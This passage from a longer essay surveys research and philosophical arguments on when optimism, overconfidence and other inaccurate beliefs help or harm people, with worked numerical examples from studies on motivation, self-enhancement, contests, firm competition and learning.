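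The optimal beliefs in the model can also be ones that few people would want. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* discusses an example in which a person's effort and luck together have to reach a target. Suppose the target is 2, luck averages 0 with a variance of 1, and the person's loss is the square of the amount by which she misses the target plus the square of her effort. With accurate beliefs, she makes an effort of 1 and both expects and suffers an average loss of 3. An unrestrained optimist convinces herself that luck will supply the whole 2, so she makes no effort. She expects a loss of 0 but suffers an average loss of 5. The average of these two losses is 2.5, which is less than 3, so by Brunnermeier and Parker's measure she is better off than the accurate person.

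This result depends on giving anticipation the same weight as the outcome. If anticipation had a weight of less than 40%, the accurate person would do better. If each unit of excess credence also brings later disappointment worth c, the net benefit per unit is a − c. When c is larger than a, a person does better by being slightly pessimistic and enjoying the surprise.

### Confidence as a remedy for weak will

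Optimism can improve people's choices if they would otherwise choose badly. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole start from the idea that people with more ability usually gain more from effort, so confidence in one's ability makes effort seem more worthwhile. They argue that this makes confidence valuable to people with imperfect willpower. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Confidence*, describes a person who builds up the self-esteem of his "future selves" to stop them from procrastinating.

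Suppose a student can pass an exam only if she studies tonight. She values passing at 100 and avoiding the effort of studying at 30. In the morning, she wants to study tonight if that would give her a chance of passing above 0.3. In the evening, she gives anything in the future only half its value, so she will study only if she thinks the chance is above 0.6. If the true chance is 0.5 and she knows it, she won't study and will give up an average gain of 20. If she mistakenly thinks the chance is 0.65, she will study.

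Her false belief, like the fast clock, helps by making up for another failing. But if the true chance is 0.2, a credence of 0.65 makes her study for an exam she will probably fail, for an average loss of 10. Bénabou and Tirole accept that people have to weigh the benefit of confidence against this risk.

People in their model keep up their confidence by managing what they remember, which is difficult for someone who knows she does it. Suppose a teacher sometimes warns a student that she is weak in the subject. If the student studies, her chance of passing is 0.4 when she has been warned and 0.7 when she hasn't. She always forgets warnings by the evening and knows that she does, so she learns nothing from not remembering one.

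If warnings come only one time in five, she will put her chance at 0.64 and study every evening. Forgetting helps her, because she gains 10 on average from studying on the days with a warning. If warnings come half the time, she will put her chance at 0.55 and never study, because she can no longer trust the good news. She then misses the average gain of 40 from studying on the days without a warning. Bénabou and Tirole similarly conclude that positive thinking can improve people's lives but can also be self-defeating.

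A weak-willed person doesn't always need a false belief to carry out a plan. Like Ulysses, the student could bind herself in advance, for example by arranging in the morning to study with a friend. She would then study as planned while keeping an accurate view of the exam.

### Does optimism improve performance?

Many people believe that optimism helps them succeed, but it is hard to tell from everyday experience. Optimistic athletes often do better than pessimistic ones, but good athletes also have more reason to be optimistic. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, separated the effect of optimism from the effect of ability by randomly choosing which people to make optimistic.

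In the first of these experiments, participants practised guessing strangers' ages from photographs. The researchers then told half of them, chosen at random, that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the other half that they would probably get 30% right. The first group then expected to score 66% and the second 44%. Other people, the "predictors", learned how the experiment worked and estimated how each group would score.

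The researchers repeated the experiment with maths tests and with puzzles from the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which the reader looks for a man hidden in a crowd. The table compares the two groups of test-takers. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

| Test | Optimists' score | Pessimists' score | Gap that predictors expected | Actual difference |
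|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 14 points | 0.24 |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 12 points | 0.06 |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 29 points | 0.02 |
| Maths, online, with a third group given no forecast | 38.4% | 45.0% | 15 points | −0.33 |
| Finding Waldo, out of 12 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 0.11 |

None of the differences in the optimists' favour was statistically significant. The pessimists did significantly better in the fourth test, but they had also done better during practice, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this. Weighted by the number of test-takers, the average difference across all five tests is about 0.01 standard deviations. Leaving out the fourth test raises it to 0.1, which is still small.

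The predictors expected far more. Another group of predictors, who knew exactly how optimistic the test-takers had been, made the same mistake, so the error didn't come only from overestimating how much the forecasts had raised people's hopes.

Optimism did make people try for longer. The Waldo test had no time limit, and optimists spent 15.0 minutes on it while pessimists spent 12.4, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. But in about a fifth more time, the optimists found only 5% more Waldos. Tenney and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1990 experiment, in which raising students' belief in their own ability led them to complete more problems on a verbal task but not to get more of them right.

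These tests were short, and persistence could matter much more over months of training or years of building a business. But people could also persist towards something they will never achieve, and Tenney and colleagues cite research finding that giving up unreachable goals is good for well-being. The evidence suggests that optimism might get Kelly's athlete to train more but would do little for her performance on the day.

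Tenney and colleagues also asked people how optimistic others should be. In one scenario, Jane has invested in a new business and has a 65% chance of success. Participants recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had to make decisions based on her chances, such as how to plan her other finances. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because Jane probably has to do both in the same week, and she can't easily switch from one credence to another.

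### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

In an essay of 1882, the philosopher and psychologist William James imagined a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a dangerous leap. If he is confident, he will jump well and survive, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate and fall to his death. Either belief would turn out to be true. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, quotes James's advice: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself".

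Whether accuracy and usefulness conflict for the climber depends on how his confidence affects his chances. Suppose first that his chance of success is 0.1 if his credence in success is below 0.5, and 0.9 if it is above 0.5. Credences of 0.1 and 0.9 are then equally accurate, since each matches the chance it produces and has an average squared error of 0.09. Accuracy gives him no reason to prefer either, so he can choose 0.9, which will probably save his life, without believing anything his evidence doesn't support.

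Now suppose that his chance of survival rises steadily with his confidence, so that a credence of x gives him a chance of 0.2 + 0.6x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Certainty would be inaccurate, but it would give him a chance of 0.8, which is 0.3 higher than the accurate belief would.

If he knows the formula, he will find it hard to stay certain, because he will realise that his chance is really 0.8 and lower his credence to match. His chance will then fall to 0.68, and if he corrects himself again it will fall to about 0.61. Each correction is reasonable, but repeated corrections take him back to 0.5. In the first example, a confident climber who corrects himself settles at 0.9.

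Certainty also makes a climber a worse judge of whether to jump. If there were a path down with a 0.9 chance of getting him home safely, a climber with a credence of 0.5 in making the leap would take the path, while one who was certain of making it would jump, with only a 0.8 chance of success. James's climber avoids this problem because he has no other way out.

Experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest how strongly confidence affects success on ordinary tests. In the age-guessing test, a 22-point rise in expected scores went with a 3-point rise in actual scores, and in the first maths test with a rise of about 1 point. The slope is therefore between 0.06 and 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the climber's case. If the climber's chance were 0.45 + 0.1x, the accurate credence would still be 0.5, but certainty would raise his chance only to 0.55. Fear might well matter more on a cliff than in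 a maths test, but the experiments didn't measure that.

#### Leap and Promotion

When a credence affects its own accuracy, one can judge that accuracy by whether the credence matches the chance or by how far it will be from the truth on average once the result is known. The table gives both measures for the climber whose chance is 0.2 + 0.6x.

| Credence | Chance of success | Average squared error |
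|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only the credence of 0.5 matches the chance, but it has the largest average error of the three. A climber who is certain of success is completely right 80% of the time and completely wrong the other 20%, while a climber with a credence of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whether or not the climb succeeds.

Hilary Greaves, who invented the case of Emily and the mind-reading children, sharpens the puzzle with two other cases. In one, Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so any credence he has will match the chance. The average squared error of a credence x is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and zero when x is 0 or 1.

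In an example called Promotion, an employee has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people without confidence. She can't act, so she will seem unconfident only if she really is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her credence equals her chance only at 0.5, which also gives the smallest average squared error, 0.25. But if she wants the promotion, the most useful credence is 0, because she will then certainly get it, even though she is certain she won't. Carr gives a similar example from the television comedy *Arrested Development*, in which an actor auditions for the part of a frightened prisoner. He is more likely to get the part if he believes he won't, because then he will really be frightened.

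Accuracy and usefulness therefore conflict completely in Promotion. They don't conflict in Leap, where certainty of success is both perfectly accurate and the most useful belief. But certainty of failure is just as accurate, so again usefulness is the only basis for choosing between the two certainties.

Greaves thinks that in Leap it is rational to have a credence of 0 or 1 but nothing in between, because only those credences are sure to match the truth. Carr disagrees, using an almost identical case. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose you previously thought that, if this were true, you would have a 0.5 chance of success. The standard rule for learning from evidence is to adopt the credence you previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true, so your credence should now be 0.5.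 But to maximise your expected accuracy, you should become certain either that you will succeed or that you will fail.

Carr thinks it is rational to keep your confidence at 0.5. The teacher has told you how confidence affects handstands, but hasn't given you any evidence that you will succeed. Carr seems to be right by Kelly's evidence-based definition of epistemic rationality, but Greaves has a good case by Yudkowsky's accuracy-based one.

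Carr also recognises a difficulty for her own view. Many philosophers justify the standard rule by saying that following it is the best way to be accurate, but they calculate accuracy as if the truth didn't depend on the believer's credence. When it does, following the rule sometimes makes people less accurate than they could be. Philosophers can keep the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy and accept exceptions to the rule, or keep the rule and find another justification for it. Carr prefers to keep the rule, but she accepts that philosophers have yet to explain why we should follow it.

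Carr retells a case by Selim Berker that makes her view easier to accept. A woman has an illness from which 80% of patients don't recover. If she believes she will recover, she will. Berker thinks she isn't epistemically required to believe it, even though the belief would be true. She would still have an excellent practical reason to want the belief.

### Positive illusions and well-being

Illnesses that respond to belief in this way are a philosopher's invention, but psychologists have long suspected that milder false beliefs are good for people. In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people don't see themselves accurately. They claimed that most people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future, and that these positive illusions help people be happy, care about others and do productive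 work.

Even if that is right, it is not enough to support McKay and Dennett's claim that natural selection favored positive illusions themselves, because being happier does not necessarily increase reproductive success.

Some apparent illusions may be accurate beliefs. Psychologists often point out that most drivers think they are better than average. Cokely and Feltz reply that most drivers may be right, because a small number of people cause the vast majority of accidents. If ten drivers in a hundred cause three accidents each and the rest cause none, the average is 0.3 accidents per driver, and 90 of the hundred are better than average.

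Self-enhancement is the tendency to have an unrealistically positive view of oneself. *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2019) is the largest review of the link between self-enhancement and well-being, covering 299 samples with a total of 126,916 people. People who self-enhanced more tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, and to have more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

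The effects on relationships were mixed. People who exaggerated how warm and caring they were tended to seem warm and caring to others, while those who exaggerated qualities such as competence and assertiveness tended to seem more competent but less warm. Strangers valued self-enhancers more highly, but people who had known them for a long time didn't.

The link with well-being calls for caution, partly because the same people usually rate both themselves and their happiness. Someone who answers every question cheerfully will report a high opinion of herself and a happy life, even if neither causes the other. The blog Replication Index points out that the positive link in the review appears in studies where people rated their own well-being. It also discusses a study that compared several measures of positive illusions with peers' ratings of people's mental health and found no significant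 correlation.

A third factor could also make people both content and pleased with themselves. Sedikides (2022), in *Self-enhancement and physical health*, reports that the link between self-enhancement and psychological health is partly heritable, so some of the same genes may contribute to both. Sedikides also cites studies in which self-enhancement seems to improve psychological health, so a shared cause may not be the whole explanation.

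#### A high opinion or an inflated one

Even if thinking well of themselves makes people happier, the benefit might come from the high opinion and not from the exaggeration. Psychologists usually measure exaggeration by comparing people's opinion of themselves with a more objective measure, such as a test score, so it is easy to confuse the effect of a high opinion with the effect of an exaggerated one. Suppose that well-being depends only on how highly people rate themselves, and consider four people.

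| Real ability | Self-rating | Exaggeration | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | +4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The person who exaggerates has a well-being of 8, the two accurate people average 6, and the person who underrates herself has 4. The accurate person with high ability also has 8, so the other accurate person has 4, the same as the person who underrates herself. Being wrong therefore makes no difference to anyone's well-being, although comparing 8 with the average of 6 makes exaggeration seem to help.

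In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) compared people's views of their reasoning ability and vocabulary with their test results, using five studies with a total of 2,823 people. They used statistical methods that can distinguish between the six hypotheses they tested, including that accurate self-knowledge is best, that more exaggeration is better and that slight exaggeration is best.

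How positively people saw themselves was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment. Exaggeration made a difference in a few cases, but the evidence was generally against the hypotheses that accuracy or slight exaggeration is best. Neither knowing the truth about their vocabulary nor being wrong about it seems to make people any happier.

If this is right, someone with modest abilities might still be happier with a false belief, because a high opinion of himself would have to be false. Someone with real strengths could get the same benefit by noticing them. A person might also raise his opinion of himself without any error by caring more about the abilities he has and less about those he lacks.

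#### Are depressed people more realistic?

If illusions keep people happy, we might expect people without them to be less happy. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported evidence for this from a study in which students pressed a button and judged how much control it gave them over a light. According to The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic*, the depressed students judged their control more accurately, while the others overestimated it. The idea that depressed people see themselves and their prospects more clearly became known as depressive realism, and Taylor and Brown used it to support their argument.

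Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the button task with about 250 online workers and 134 students, and used newer methods to measure overconfidence. They found no sign that people with more symptoms of depression were less likely to overestimate their control or were less overconfident.

Depressive realism would have been weak evidence for the benefits of illusion even if the experiment had replicated. Depression could make people less inclined to think they controlled the light, rather than accuracy making them depressed. The task could also have made depressed people look more accurate than they are, because a person who always assumes she has no control will be right when the button does nothing but wrong when it works.

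## Overconfidence

People with a high opinion of themselves may be happier, but they also have to decide which rivals to challenge, which businesses to start and when to give up. Psychologists and economists use "overconfidence" for several different mistakes that affect these decisions. Some of these mistakes can help a person in a contest even when they don't improve the person's mood or effort.

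### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish three mistakes:

- Overestimation is thinking that one's performance, ability or chance of success is better than it is. A student who got three quiz questions right and thinks she got five has overestimated her score.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one is better than other people. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself.
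- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range is usually too narrow.

Moore and Healy tested whether these mistakes go together by giving 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated the probability of every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen person who had already taken the quiz. They earned more money for more accurate predictions. Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, report the average estimates that students made after each quiz but before they saw their marks:

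| Quiz | Real score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of the other person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but thought the other person had beaten them by 1.45 points. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores and thought they had done better than the other person. They were too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty. The ranges they thought had about a 90% chance of containing the real score contained it only 73% of the time.

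Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very hard and she feels she got 1. Because that feeling might be wrong, she estimates 1.5. She has less evidence about how another student did, so she moves less far from 5 and guesses that he got 3. If both actually got 1, she has overestimated her score and underplaced herself, but she has used her evidence sensibly, so her estimates can be epistemically rational even though they are inaccurate.

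This pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, but they think their own risk is lower than other smokers'.

Moore and Healy accept that the explanation does little to explain overprecision. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) found more overplacement on easy quizzes than a model of rational learning could explain.

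Overprecision can be severe among experts. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The ranges contained the return only 33% of the time. In another study, doctors were 88% confident in their diagnoses of pneumonia, but only 20% of the diagnoses were right.

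Evidence of one mistake is therefore poor evidence of another. Most drivers think they are better than average, but as Collins points out in *Overconfidence*, that doesn't show that overconfidence led a chief executive into a disastrous merger.

### A contest over something valuable

In 2011 the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed a model in which natural selection favours people who overestimate their own strength. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) describe the model in *Evolution*. Two people want the same thing, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, that person gets it. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger wins. If neither does, nobody gets it. Each person claims it if they think they are stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly.

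A simple numerical example shows why overconfidence can help. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and a fight costs each person 2. Either person may be stronger by up to 10 units, with every difference in that range equally likely. Everyone misjudges the opponent's strength by one unit, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. Accurate people know their own strength, while overconfident people overestimate theirs by one unit.

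The bias changes an overconfident person's decision in only two situations, which are equally likely:

- She is slightly stronger than her opponent, by less than one unit, but her opponent looks stronger than he is. An accurate person would back off, but she claims the resource. Half the time her opponent backs off and she gets 4. The other half, she wins a fight and is left with 2. She gains 3 on average.
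- She is weaker than her opponent by between one and two units, but her opponent looks weaker than he is. An accurate person would again back off, but she claims the resource, and so does her opponent. She loses the fight and 2 units.

Overconfidence gains her 3 in one situation and loses her 2 in the other, so it helps on average. If the resource is worth r and the harm from a fight is c, the average gain is r − c/2 and the loss is c. Overconfidence then helps when r is more than 1.5 times c, which matches the threshold of 3/2 for r/c that Johnson and colleagues give for the 2011 model when errors in judging opponents take only two values. When the errors can be of any size, the threshold falls to about 0.7, so overconfidence can help even if the resource is worth less than the harm from a fight.

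The table shows the average payoff from one meeting in the simple version.

| | Against an accurate opponent | Against an overconfident opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate person | 1.900 | 1.775 |
| Overconfident person | 1.925 | 1.800 |

Overconfident people do better than accurate people against both accurate and overconfident opponents, so they become more common. But when everyone is overconfident, the average payoff is 1.8, compared with 1.9 when everyone is accurate, and people fight in 10% of meetings instead of 2.5%. Selection can therefore favour a belief even when everyone would be better off if nobody held it.

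If the resource is worth only 2, the overconfident person gains 1 in the first situation and loses 2 in the second, so accurate people do better. If the resource is worth less than a third of the harm from a fight, even accurate people claim it too often, and a newcomer who underrates her own strength by one unit does better than they do. Van Veelen and Nowak add that Johnson and Fowler's model can produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident people.

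### Accurate beliefs and a readiness to fight

The overconfident person in this model claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger. An accurate person could make the same choices by claiming it unless her opponent seemed more than one unit stronger. Van Veelen and Nowak point out that evolution could have produced the winning behaviour either way, and that the model doesn't show which one describes us. McKay and Dennett raised the same objection to error management theory.

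The accurate person also has an advantage if the value of the prize varies. Suppose that half of all prizes are worth 4 and the other half are worth 2. Overconfidence gains 0.025 per meeting when the prize is worth 4 and loses 0.025 when it is worth 2, so its average gain is zero. Someone who knows her own strength can fight readily for the valuable prizes and hold back for the others.

Johnson and colleagues accept that in the 2011 model overconfident people behave like fully informed rational people who add a particular "risk premium" to every decision, but reply that the biased person needs much less information to do so. This reply is strongest if the stakes were usually similar over human evolution, so that one fixed bias suited most contests. If the stakes varied a lot, people had to notice how much a prize was worth anyway, and could have used that knowledge to decide when to fight.

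Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) put the objection more generally in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*. They distinguish bias in what a person thinks (cognitive bias) from bias in the results of what the person does (outcome bias). They argue that the best way to behave can include a cognitive bias but not an outcome bias. To explain why evolution produced a false belief rather than a bolder policy, researchers have to show how the mind was limited.

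Van Veelen and Nowak mention another way for overconfidence to spread. A gambler who thinks he is good at roulette will lose money on average, but the people who win most will all be gamblers. Suppose 1,000 people each bet $1 on a single number, with a 1 in 37 chance of winning $35, and another 1,000 don't play. About 27 gamblers will finish ahead. If only the 20 richest people have children, every parent will be a gambler. But this explains the spread of gambling better than the spread of the false belief, because someone who knew the odds, and knew that only the richest would have children, would also gamble.

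There are also doubts about whether people are overconfident in the situations where these theories predict it. The error management explanation of optimism predicts overconfidence when success would bring a lot and failure would do little harm. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that this explanation is hard to match with the existing data, some of which contradicts it. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, point to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains. Overconfidence encourages people to act and loss aversion holds them back, so a person may overestimate her chances without taking more risks than someone with accurate beliefs would.

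### A false belief as a commitment

In the contest above, opponents respond to how strong a person looks, not to what she believes. If opponents know about a false belief and change their behaviour because of it, the belief can have an effect that a bold policy can't.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product and choose their output at the same time. The price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus total output. If both firms understand this, each makes 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16.

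Now suppose one firm thinks that the price falls only half as fast as it really does when output rises. It will want to make more. Its rival, which understands the market and knows how this firm behaves, will make less to avoid driving the price down too far. By He and Libgober's formulas, the results are:

| Firm's belief | Its output | Rival's output | Profit per unit | Its total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
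| Correct | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price falls half as fast as it does | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The mistaken firm earns more, and its rival's profit falls to 9.

A firm with correct beliefs would like its rival to make only 3 units, but it can't achieve this by announcing that it will make 6. If the rival did make 3, the correct firm would do best by making 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25. The rival knows this and won't believe the announcement. The mistaken firm would make 6, because it thinks 6 is the best response to 3. Its false belief commits it to that output, as the ropes committed Ulysses to staying at the mast, except that the purpose here is to influence someone else.

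The mistaken firm can learn from the market without discovering its error. When total output is 9 and profit per unit is 3, it concludes that demand is weaker than it is. With both mistakes, it correctly predicts the price at the output it has chosen.

He and Libgober also describe an "illusion of control", a belief closer to everyday overconfidence. A firm with this illusion thinks that the price depends only on its own output and not on its rival's. If the illusion takes the right form, the firm will choose 6 units whatever its rival does. It will again earn 18, the most it can earn with any belief against a rival that understands the market.

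#### When the commitment fails

Rivals can respond to a belief only if they can tell who holds it. If nobody can tell, everyone faces the same mixture of opponents. In that case, as He and Libgober show, people with correct beliefs can't do worse than people with false ones, provided that everyone plays only one kind of game and knows how their opponents behave. This is because people with correct beliefs already choose the best response.

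The advantage also shrinks when the mistake becomes common. By the same formulas, if every firm thought that the price fell half as fast as it does, each would make 4.8 units and earn 11.52, compared with 16 if all were correct. But a single correct firm among them would earn even less, 10.24, so the mistake could persist. As in the contest over a resource, everybody does worse because selection rewards a belief that gives its holder an advantage over others.

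He and Libgober call a model of the world correctly specified if it allows for the truth and misspecified otherwise. Adding possibilities to a correctly specified model gives no advantage that a rational population couldn't withstand, because a person who still allows for the truth can learn it and behave like everyone else. A person can gain from this kind of commitment only if no amount of evidence could make them believe the truth.

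A fixed belief may not suit every situation. Suppose a firm sells equally often in two markets. Profit per unit is 12 minus total output in the large market, as before, and 6 minus total output in the small one. A firm convinced it should always make 6 units earns 18 in the large market but nothing in the small one, where its own output reduces the profit per unit to zero. It averages 9, while a firm with correct beliefs averages 10. A firm that misjudges how fast the price falls, but learns how strong demand is in each market, makes 6 units in the large market and 3 in the small one. It earns 18 and 4.5, an average of 11.25.

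He and Libgober generalise this difference between beliefs that never change and false models that still allow some learning. When a single commitment is good in every game that people play, a dogmatic belief that produces it can beat the correct model. They identify a geometric condition on the games under which no single fixed belief about them can outperform the correct model on average. If the correct model also does worse than the best possible commitment in at least one game, only a false model that lets its holder learn, and so behave differently in different games, can displace it.

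This effect on opponents explains why overconfidence can be more useful than accurate beliefs combined with bold action, but only in a narrow range of cases. Opponents have to recognise the overconfident person, understand how her mistake affects her behaviour and have something to gain by giving way. These conditions are unlikely to hold for overconfidence about general knowledge, such as the length of the Nile.

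### Status, market entry and trading

Experiments on social status suggest that people respond to overconfidence in others. In 2012 Cameron Anderson and three colleagues, including Moore, published studies of whether people who overrate their abilities gain more respect. In one, students placed cities on a map without borders, first alone and then with a partner. Those who had overestimated how they ranked against others on the task seemed more competent to their partners.

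In another study, about 240 business students marked the names, events and books they knew on a list of historical items. Some of the items were made up, so students who marked many of those were claiming knowledge they couldn't have. At the end of the term, these students had higher status among the classmates in their project groups. Overconfident people tended to talk more, sound sure of themselves and seem relaxed, and others took this as a sign of ability.

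Their groups had little opportunity to find out how able anyone really was. In three later studies, group members did find out, and they still viewed the overconfident people positively. This is good evidence that overconfidence can help people get ahead in groups, at least for a few weeks. It doesn't show that groups make better decisions by listening to overconfident people, or that overconfidence raises fitness as well as status.

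Overconfidence looks much less useful when success depends on skill. In an experiment published in 1999 by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a limited capacity. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If the capacity was four, nine entrants would break even as a group, and ten would lose $10 in total.

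In some rounds, the experimenters ranked players at random, and in others by their scores on puzzles or trivia questions. More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. Most entrants expected to make a profit themselves but expected entrants as a whole to lose money. The increase in entry was larger when people had volunteered knowing that skill at trivia would matter. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

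The players were overplacing themselves. Moore and Healy's results suggest that people tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. Moore and Healy suggest that this is why so many people open restaurants, bars and clothes shops, which look easy to run, and why so many of these businesses close. The same tendency could lead too few people to enter industries that look difficult.

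People who volunteer for a contest of skill don't always expect to win it. Moore and Healy recruited students with an advertisement for "Tons o' Trivia", which was likely to attract enthusiasts. Camerer and Lovallo's results suggest that such volunteers would show overplacement, but before each quiz the students expected to score 5.36 on average and expected the other person to score the same.

Share trading is a harder test because a buyer's confidence does not make a share rise. In 2001 Brad Barber and Terrance Odean compared the investments of men and women in more than 35,000 households with accounts at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1997. Psychologists had found men more overconfident than women about financial matters, so Barber and Odean expected men to trade more and lose more by doing so.

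Barber and Odean found that men traded shares 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72 points, a difference of $930 a year on an investment of $100,000. They did not measure each investor's confidence, so some of the difference could be because men enjoyed trading more. But trading also reduced women's returns, which suggests that many investors of both sexes were too sure that they knew which shares to buy.

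### How overconfidence distorts learning

Overconfident investors, entrepreneurs and quiz-takers get plenty of feedback, but in 2018 the economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed that feedback can make an overconfident person's beliefs less accurate. Someone who firmly overestimates her own ability blames disappointing results on other factors, and so draws false conclusions about those factors.

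*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) uses an advertising example with the same mistaken beliefs as the 2018 model. Suppose a saleswoman's talent brings in sales of 10, and each unit of effort adds another 10. An effort of x costs her x²/2, so her best effort is 10. Her sales are then 110, which leaves her with 60 after the cost of 50.

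Suppose she is certain that her talent brings in 19, but is open to revising her estimate of how much each unit of effort adds. She begins with the correct estimate, 10, and puts in 10 units of effort. She expects sales of 119 but gets 110. Because she doesn't question her talent, she concludes that her effort brought in only 91, or 9.1 per unit. She therefore cuts her effort to 9.1, and her sales fall to 101. This is still less than she expects, so she lowers her estimate again, to 9.01. Her estimate eventually settles at 9.

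At that point, she expects 19 from talent and 81 from effort, which matches her actual sales of 100. But she now has two false beliefs instead of one, and she keeps only 59.5 after the cost of effort. She loses 0.5 only because she learned from her results. Her original mistake would have done no harm by itself, because the best level of effort doesn't depend on talent.

The loss grows quickly as she becomes more overconfident:

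| Overrates her talent by | Effort she settles on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 21 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 24 | 6 | 8 |

If she overrates her talent by more than 25, each cut in effort makes her results more disappointing, and she keeps cutting until she makes as little effort as she can. Underrating her talent is less harmful. If she underrates it by 24, she comes to think effort is more valuable than it is and settles on an effort of 12, for a loss of only 2.

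The saleswoman could discover her mistake by changing how hard she works for a while and comparing the results. Her sales would fall by 10, not 9, for each unit of effort she gave up. But she has no reason to try this if she is certain about her talent and her results match her expectations.

#### Mistakes that survive correct reasoning

Kaji and colleagues proved in December 2026 that even someone less certain than she is may never find out the truth. In their model, a person is uncertain about both numbers, considers the true values possible, and updates her beliefs correctly. She also plans ahead, so she is willing to experiment if the information is worth more than what she gives up to get it.

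Suppose she believes, with some confidence but not certainty, that talent brings in 19 and each unit of effort brings in 9. At an effort of 9, her sales average 100, as she expects. Trying an effort of 8 would help her tell whether she is right, since she would expect sales of 91 but average only 90. But her sales vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1, so one trial wouldn't be enough to tell. By her estimates, each trial would lose her 0.5.

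If she tried a smaller change, to an effort of 8.9, she would lose only 0.005 each time, a hundredth as much. But the difference between what she expects and what she would get would also shrink, from 1 to 0.1, so she would need a hundred times as many trials to learn as much, and would lose the same amount in total. The more confident she becomes, the less she expects to gain from checking. Eventually she stops varying her effort enough to learn any more about what it brings in.

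Kaji and colleagues prove that if she starts with sufficiently firm beliefs near a mistaken pair like this one, she is almost certain to stay near it, as long as she gives future gains even slightly less weight than present ones. They also prove that in nearly all ordinary cases, a person who acts optimally will never learn the exact effect of her actions. She may even know this in advance. Their *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) gives a similar result for people who don't plan ahead and for those who follow simple rules that change smoothly with their beliefs.

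This result doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free evidence is worth having, because evidence isn't free here. The only way to get it is to do something that seems worse than the best available choice. Even if she never learns the exact truth, her final estimate could be very close to it. Her estimate can also be too high or too low, so the result helps to explain how overconfidence can last but not why people are overconfident in the first place.

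Kaji and colleagues note that the result might change if people could learn from something other than their own choices. The saleswoman could learn a great deal from a colleague's sales figures, or from a broken leg that kept her from working as hard as usual for a few months.

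## Self-deception and beliefs held for their effect on other people

Self-deception involves mishandling contrary evidence that one has. The saleswoman who overrates her talent is wrong about herself, but she isn't deceiving herself, because her results match what she expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-deception (2023) describes it as acquiring and keeping a belief, or at least professing one, despite strong evidence against it, because of a desire or emotion that favours the belief. Philosophers dispute almost every part of that description.

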